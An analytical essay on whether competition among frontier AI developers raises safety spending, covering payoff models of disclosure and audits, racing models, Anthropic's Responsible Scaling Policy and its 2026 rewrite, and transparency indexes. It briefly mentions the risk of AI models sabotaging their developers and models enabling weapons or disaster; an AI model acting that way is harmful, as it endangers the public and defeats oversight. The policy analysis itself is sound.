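# Disclosure, Audits and Shared Standards as Complements to Competition on AI Safety

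## Competing on safety and what the competition lacks

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Policy writers call them frontier developers, and laws that use the term add thresholds for computing power and revenue. These companies compete for customers, staff and capital. They also decide, largely for themselves, how much to spend on safety, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities before release, blocking requests for help with weapons, and protecting model files from theft. People disagree about whether competition raises that spending, called a "race to the top", or lowers it, called a "race to the bottom".

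In a race to the bottom, developers cut safety effort to avoid falling behind. In the usual account, given in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one company shortens its safety testing to release earlier, and its rivals lose position and shorten theirs. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, with roughly the same competitive positions as before. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace the problem to first-mover advantages, which make it profitable to release a product too early.

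In a race to the top, developers gain by matching or exceeding each other's safety practices. The best-known attempt to start one is the safety policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later said it did so partly in the hope that other companies would introduce similar policies. This works only if somebody rewards the safer developer, such as customers, staff, investors or regulators.

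Customers are the most likely to reward safety. A hospital or bank that builds on an AI model loses money when the model leaks records or invents figures, so it has reason to pay for a model that does so less often. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead to considerable investment in preventing many ordinary accidents of this kind. Researchers with rare skills can choose their employer, and some would rather not work for a company they consider reckless. Regulators can leave a careful developer alone, or require its rivals to adopt its practices and bear the same costs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that market demand and fear of costly regulation could give companies a profit motive for safety, but that a race may distort their calculation of what is profitable.

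It is harder to tell how much investors value safety. A catastrophe would ruin their stake, but so might falling behind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that it would slow development only together with the rest of the industry. This is one commentator's reading, but a company that expected investors to pay extra for caution would presumably have advertised its caution more.

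All of these people reward the developer they *believe* to be safe. They cannot watch the tests or inspect the safeguards, and two developers may both truthfully report good results on completely different tests.

### The instruments and their names

Developers already publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. For example, Anthropic promised in its original framework to apply stricter safeguards once a model's biological knowledge could help someone create a dangerous weapon. A system card is a report released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. It might record how often the model helped testers posing as criminals, before and after the developer added filters.

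A disclosure requirement obliges developers to publish specified safety information or give it to a regulator. For instance, California's law SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Other instruments involve outsiders. In an external evaluation, people outside the company that built a model test it. For example, a government institute might get early access to a model and try to make it break into a simulated computer network. In a third-party audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. An auditor might read a company's internal logs to see whether the filters described in the system card were running on the day of release. A model can do well in an evaluation even if an audit would show that the company has broken its promises.

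A shared standard is a test, threshold or reporting format that several developers use, so that outsiders can compare their results. If every frontier developer gave its models the same hacking tasks with the same time limit, a buyer could compare the scores directly.

### What honesty earns

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 3 units of money, and buyers pay 5 more to a developer they believe is safe. A developer that installs the safeguard and says so gains 5 − 3 = 2. A developer that falsely claims to have installed it gains the full 5 as long as nobody finds out, so it does better than the honest one.

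Now let p be the probability that somebody exposes the false claim. Exposure costs the developer the 5 and brings a fine of 1. The false claim then earns, on average,

5 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 5 − 6p

and honesty pays only when 2 is more than 5 − 6p, which means when p exceeds one half. At p = 0.1 the lie still earns 4.4, more than twice what honesty does. At p = 0.6 it earns 1.4.

More generally, if the safeguard costs c, buyers pay b extra and the fine is f, honesty is more profitable when the chance of detection, p, exceeds c/(b + f). When c is 3 and b is 5, raising the fine from 1 to 10 lowers this threshold from one half to one fifth. A heavy fine can therefore make up for weak detection, but no fine is large enough if p is zero.

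Disclosure raises p because it gives people something definite to check. An employee, a journalist or a rival may know whether the claim "We test every model for this ability before release" is false, whereas "We take safety seriously" is so vague that it can hardly be false. But most readers of a system card can't see the company's records, so disclosure alone might raise p from 0.1 to, say, 0.3, where lying still has the higher payoff, at 3.2. An auditor who reads the logs could raise p above one half.

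The auditor also has to be good at the job. If the audit condemns honest developers by mistake with probability q, an honest developer earns 2 − 6q, and honesty is more profitable than dishonesty only when p − q exceeds one half. An auditor who condemned companies at random would not change anyone's behaviour, and neither would one who saw everything but kept quiet for fear of losing the contract. The audit's effect therefore depends heavily on auditor independence, which means freedom from pressure by the audited company over selection, pay, access and publication.

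A careful developer has a further reason to want these measures. The example assumed that buyers keep paying 5, but buyers who know that lying is profitable will discount safety claims. If they think half of all such claims are false, they will offer about 2.5, and the honest developer, who has spent 3, loses 0.5. It then either stops installing the safeguard or leaves the market to developers who never installed it.

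Audits do not stop a developer that can choose its own test from picking an easy one that costs 1, passing it, and truthfully announcing that its model passed a safety test. If buyers cannot tell the difference, the developer earns 5 − 1 = 4, twice the honest developer's 2. Raising p does not help, because there is no false statement to expose. With a common hard test, which a model passes only if the real safeguard is in place, a developer can honestly get the 5 only by spending 3. The common test must be hard, because an easy one would let every developer earn 4 without installing the safeguard.

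### Where buyers pay nothing extra

The argument so far depends on buyers paying 5 extra for the safeguard. Suppose instead that it protects people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a weapon that a model helped someone design, and that buyers will not pay extra for it. A developer that installs it then earns −3, compared with 0 for one that does not. Even perfect disclosure and audits would not make installing it profitable, because a developer that makes no claim about the safeguard has nothing to hide.

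Competition is probably a weak incentive to prevent the gravest risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is optimistic about ordinary accidents but argues that the same logic fails for catastrophes, because they are so rare and uncertain that preventing them brings no dependable competitive advantage. Competition may therefore work best on failures that customers notice.

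Of the instruments in the example, only a binding minimum helps here: a rule that every developer must install the safeguard or pay a penalty F. If the regulator catches offenders with probability p, going without the safeguard earns −pF on average, so complying is the better choice once pF exceeds 3. With a penalty of 10, the regulator has to catch offenders more than 30% of the time. Disclosure and audits are useful here too, because the regulator, like a buyer, needs to know which developers have installed the safeguard.

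Rewards for safety can improve the leading developers without changing the least careful one. When any one company could cause a harm, much of the risk depends on the least careful company, so binding it is a separate task. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) makes this point about voluntary codes, which are unenforced and only as good as their weakest link. It proposes an enforced baseline, with market rewards for firms that go beyond it. Steven Adler, who writes the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, argued in April 2025 for minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor" where a race to the top falls short.

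*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a related gap, for the speed of development rather than for safeguards. The model has three developers racing, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the others slow only part of the way and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a common rule holds all three to that pace, the risk falls to 6 percent. One developer's restraint achieves 27 percent of the rule's reduction in risk, and the share is 28 and 30 percent for two milder degrees of restraint. The 75 percent comes from a scenario exercise and should not be read as a forecast, so the comparison is more useful than the risk levels themselves.

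### When knowing more makes the race worse

In the payoff example, more information never hurts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the main theoretical warning against assuming this is true in general.

In this model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The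 teams play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each makes the best choice for itself given the others' choices.

Armstrong and colleagues solve this for three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds ε/n to the team's expected loss from disaster, because the team wins one time in n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, this gives s = 1, so neither team cuts safety.

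If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks. In the same example, a team of capability x chooses safety x/2. The stronger team still wins, so the winner has taken large risks only when both teams are weak.

If all capabilities are public, what counts is the gap between the top two. At full enmity the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success and would drop every precaution to overtake, so the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. A lead of 0.3 means safety of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. Their formulas give these overall risks for two teams:

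| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk of disaster at e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns. The other two rows switch order in the right-hand column, where enmity is milder and capability carries less weight, so even in this model, openness between rivals does not always add risk.

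The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which luck also affects who wins. In these races, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut more corners on safety. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads decide the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and reports that falling behind drove unsafe choices. This suggests that news about who is ahead can change how much risk people take, though a simple game is very different from decisions in a company's boardroom.

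The model is also static, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond. In their own model, two firms can. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past a definite limit. If detection is too slow, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. Faster detection does not always help, though, because when trust is middling it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) looks at capabilities that a company has built but not yet released. The longer these stay hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, and the harder mutual restraint becomes.

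This is not yet an argument about safety disclosure, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn about each other's capability, c. A safety framework, or an audit of whether a company's filters run, mostly gives information about s, the precautions, and the paper includes no case in which teams see one another's precautions before choosing their own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements between teams as a way to escape a dangerous race, and note that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

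In practice, developers disclose information about dangers and capabilities together. When a system card reports a model's score on hacking tasks, the public learns about a danger and competitors learn how good the model is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, shows that a warning can reveal capability even without a score. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a warning that certifies only the danger is still some evidence that the sender is ahead. This gives the rival a reason for caution and a reason to hurry. Where the reason to hurry is stronger, warnings sometimes speed the rival up, and the developers with the most valuable leads keep quiet more often. Paying developers to report produces more warnings, but in a wide range of cases it also makes each warning more likely to speed the rival up.

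Ding illustrates the argument with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, though Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The argument remains theoretical, but it points to a remedy, since adding a confidential channel beside the public one sharply reduces the rival's response to each public warning. A disclosure rule could similarly have developers send detailed capability results to a regulator or an auditor and publish what they do about them, though the public would then have to trust the regulator or auditor about the results themselves.

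## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies that followed it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the policy as the first safety framework of its kind.

The policy was a set of conditional promises, which Anthropic called "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a given level of capability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models it had at the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. This level required better filters and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief could use to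 run the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would need. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment.

Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would first influence its own staff, since a team that wants to release a model has a good reason to finish the safeguards if it can't release the model without them. It also hoped to start a race to the top, and to see similar policies become industry standards or shape new laws. Anthropic has since described two further hopes: that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that could persuade other companies and governments to act, and that by the time models became very capable, governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company alone.

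### Who followed, and why

OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. Four more signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the non-profit METR, counts twelve companies that have published a framework. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. xAI published a draft the same month and a final version in August.

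OpenAI's framework came five months before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge can't explain it. OpenAI was plausibly imitating Anthropic, and Williams and Freund say many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But METR was pitching the idea of such frameworks to AI companies in 2023, so Anthropic and OpenAI may partly have been responding to the same suggestion.

The evidence of government pressure is stronger for the later companies. When Meta's framework appeared, the forum post *meta frontier ai framework* predicted that several more would follow within a week, because companies would want to look as if they were keeping the Seoul promise before the next summit, in Paris. A company that publishes just before a deadline is probably responding to it. Most likely, Anthropic's policy shaped what the documents looked like, and governments determined when most companies wrote them.

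Neither influence reached every company. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul and have no framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that signed but published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Gaps like these are the basis of Adler's argument against relying on a race to the top. He grants that competition gets faults fixed when customers notice them, but argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls the challenge of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the adoption problem. He uses Meta's delay as an example of how slow any such race has been. The companies that still have no framework are stronger examples.

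### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can easily publish a framework that promises little, so Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the text of all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 50 percent for a partial approach with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

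The scores range from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. They are low partly because of the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built over decades.

They also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework, which scores 54 percent. This figure is more relevant to the race to the top, because if companies matched each other's best provisions, all of them would score close to 54 percent. Anthropic scores 20 points below the combined framework, and the median company's score is a third of the framework's.

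The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary framework scores 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. Technical difficulty seems unlikely to explain this, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. Yet only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, describes a formal risk committee of managers, and only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing on internal audit, and no company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

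However, some of the 54 percent may reflect promises that were easy to make, because a company whose models are far from any danger threshold can promise a lot without having to act on it soon. Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts, who awarded letter grades in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. One of the areas is safety frameworks:

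| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Alibaba | no framework | D- |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F |
| Mistral | no framework | F |

The two columns agree quite well, but they are not independent, because the institute borrowed its indicators for this area from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. They also cover different versions of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, while the institute's panel graded Anthropic after it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

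A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had given no company more than a C for its framework. The best grade has since risen, even though the 2026 panel complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The frameworks have become longer and more detailed, which earns marks, but their most expensive promise has become weaker. The panel also found that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers, and that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own Safety Advisory Group.

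### Whether companies kept their promises

A good framework is of little use if the company ignores it. In 2023, before the Seoul summit, leading developers made voluntary safety pledges to the White House. Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, which compiles other people's findings, puts average compliance with voluntary commitments at 53 percent. This average is hard to interpret because it could mean that most companies kept about half of their promises, or that about half of the companies kept nearly all of them.

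The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Twelve of the twenty companies, or 60 percent, have done so. This count is generous, since xAI counts the same as Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had said in its draft framework that it would share evaluation results. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. xAI published its final framework in August without those thresholds.

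Anthropic has reported much smaller lapses of its own. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It had also not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the risk from these lapses was minimal, which is probably right. In two cases, though, it resolved the problem by loosening the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and it dropped the numerical margin because nobody could yet estimate one with confidence.

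Anthropic also relaxed a requirement in May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Under the revised policy, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters. Anthropic may well be right, but when a company relaxes a requirement just as it starts to apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making an excuse.

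Published frameworks at least give rivals something to check. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has publicly criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous levels of ability in AI research.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public promise that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards were good enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this sentence and the promise to pause that it implied.

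The old promise had never been unconditional. Williams and Freund note that in the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Because this was in a footnote, many readers thought the policy was more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

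In version 3.0 Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections. It had planned to require itself to secure more capable models well enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, but it now only recommends this for the industry. In place of the old promises, Anthropic committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals that it will grade itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. One of the first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Within six weeks Anthropic announced that it had done so and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

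The rewrite also contains promises about competitors, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out for three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead.
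- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The promise for the third situation is a written commitment to a race to the top. Williams and Freund welcome it and would like other companies to copy it. But it requires another developer to move first. If every developer made only this promise, none would have to introduce a new safeguard.

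None of these promises requires a company to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race to the bottom is most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. In version 3.1 (April 2026), it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification creates no obligation.

Both promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic revised this definition in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4, of July 2026. Under the latest wording, a model does not qualify on the second ground if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough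 to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. The promises to delay therefore apply only to models far more capable than those that triggered ASL-3.

Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of the three situations has arisen. It says the promises can help only if other developers "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety. Disclosure and audits are therefore fairly directly useful, because a credible audit of a rival's safeguards could oblige Anthropic to improve its own.

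### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic gave a mixed account of its first two and a half years under the policy. It said the need to meet ASL-3 had led it to build much better filters against questions about weapons, at a reasonable cost, and some other companies had since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. But the thresholds had mostly failed to create the hoped-for agreement about risk. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

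Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the higher safety levels looked too hard for a single company to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

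Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it more enthusiastically than his employer, Anthropic, did. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he said he had never aimed to get responsible companies to slow down alone. He also argued that the old policy discouraged honest assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good. This created enormous pressure to conclude that no model had crossed one. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

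One sequence of events fits his account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold just before a model reached it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models whether or not they reached the threshold, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6.

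Karnofsky also argued that targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thought that making the filters hard to bypass was such a target, but that security against states was so difficult that it left staff to choose between long shots and small improvements. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, since some competitors would see it as an opportunity and the public, having seen no clear evidence of danger, would see it as a false alarm. He did not expect a policy like this to make any frontier developer pause alone for long, so he saw little harm in admitting it.

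The point about honesty deserves some weight because it is an insider's admission that the company's risk assessments were under strain. But version 3.0 only partly removes that strain, because Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both depend on its own judgement that a model is "highly capable".

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options when it could not meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind, or it could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down its own contribution to the risk. It could also drop the promise openly and offer something else, which is the option they prefer. They particularly like that the Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead.

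They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but admitting to high risk in a report and justifying the release anyway will not. They also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They argue that if the underlying problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation than it has.

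### Did voluntary competition fail?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. A member of the institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The order of events does not quite support blaming Anthropic's rewrite for weaker commitments elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues finished their scoring before version 3.0 appeared, and had already found commitments weakening at two other companies. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its added risk with that of competitors, which the second version had not done. xAI had dropped its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, and said only that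 it might show vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Anthropic's wider escape clause, from 2024, predates both changes. Companies may have copied each other's escape clauses as well as their safeguards, though nobody has shown that they did.

Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to write frameworks for catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund agree that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. Legislators might have demanded safety plans without them, as they do in other dangerous industries. But in Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, politicians find it much easier to require something that AI companies already do. A dozen companies had published frameworks, so critics could hardly call a law requiring one unworkable. By contrast, no company had paused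 under its framework, and Karnofsky saw no law close to requiring a pause or any other very demanding safeguard.

This suggests that the race to the top spread the part of the policy that was easy to adopt, but not the promise to stop, which might have made a company lose its position. Companies copied the document, and the law has begun to extend it to those that did not respond to pressure from customers and rivals. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. None of the four leading developers that had made some version of the promise to stop has retained it.

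By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three would require several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. None offered to pause first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

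## Scoring and publishing: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and US mine-safety reports

Frontier developers published their safety frameworks before any law required it. According to an old argument in economics, they should go much further and disclose everything buyers care about, including bad news. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each put forward a version of the argument in 1981.

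Suppose buyers would value the safeguards of three developers at 9, 6 and 3 units if they could see them. Buyers know these three values, but not which developer has which. While all three stay silent, buyers pay each the average, 6. The best developer can publish proof of its safeguards and charge 9 instead. Buyers then know that the two silent developers are worth 4.5 on average, so the middle one publishes too and gets 6. Only the worst is left, and buyers pay it 3 whether it publishes or not. Buyers now know the value of each developer's safeguards, although nobody forced any developer to disclose.

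This works only if buyers can easily check what a developer publishes, since otherwise the worst developer would claim a 9. Publishing also has to do little harm to the developer. If it lowers the developer's payoff by 2 units, perhaps because it gives away trade secrets, the best developer still publishes, because 9 − 2 = 7 is more than the 6 it gets by staying silent. But the middle one would get only 4 by publishing, compared with 4.5 by staying silent, so the process stops there.

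Buyers also have to notice when a developer doesn't publish and draw the right conclusion. Suppose publishing costs only 1. If all buyers are attentive, the middle developer publishes, because it earns 5 by publishing and 4.5 by staying silent. If half the buyers keep paying 6 to any silent developer, it earns an average of 5.25 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish.

The argument also assumes that buyers know the developer has the information. A company that never ran a test has no result to publish, and a company with a bad result can pretend it never ran the test. Finally, the argument assumes that the company knows what its audience wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns cases where the company doesn't know. For example, publishing a list of training data might please customers but lead copyright holders to sue.

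### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have measured how much AI companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), they said they also wanted the index to encourage developers to share more information.

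A company can earn up to 100 points, one for each indicator on which it publishes the required information about its leading model. The indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, labour and energy; the model's abilities, risks and safeguards; and what happens once people use it. For instance, a company can earn one point by naming the outsiders it hired to test for risks, and another by publishing its policy on protecting whistleblowers. Only about a quarter of the current indicators concern risks, safeguards, monitoring or accountability, so a high score does not necessarily mean a company is open about safety.

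Two researchers score each indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. They send the draft scores to the company, which can contest them or disclose more. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

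| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 | 41 | 14–95 |

These averages seem to show a sharp improvement followed by a collapse, but the researchers changed their methods both times.

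For the first edition of the index, the researchers searched for public documents themselves and missed some. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a critique also published by the research group EleutherAI, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) complained that the model BLOOM-Z had lost points for undisclosed data even though its documentation linked directly to the details. In 2024 the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked each company to submit a report covering them. Companies know where their own documents are, so some of the improvement in scores that year came from better searching.

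In 2025 the researchers rewrote the index, keeping nine indicators unchanged, adding 55 new ones, and making the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. They made several standards stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for in the later stages of development. They made a few other standards more lenient. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used, for example, can now earn the point by naming the supplier that does know.

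The set of companies changed too, and this accounts for most of the fall from 58 to 41. Nine companies have scores for both years:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
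| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of the nine | | 55 | 49 |

The average for these nine fell by 6 points, compared with 17 overall. Most of the difference comes from four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5, and from the absence of some companies that had done well, including the group that scored highest in 2024, with 85.

### Which disclosures rose and fell

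Between 2023 and 2024, companies' average transparency score rose from 17 to 51 percent for computing power and from 23 to 69 percent for the rules on how their models should behave. It fell from 20 to 7 percent for access to their training data.

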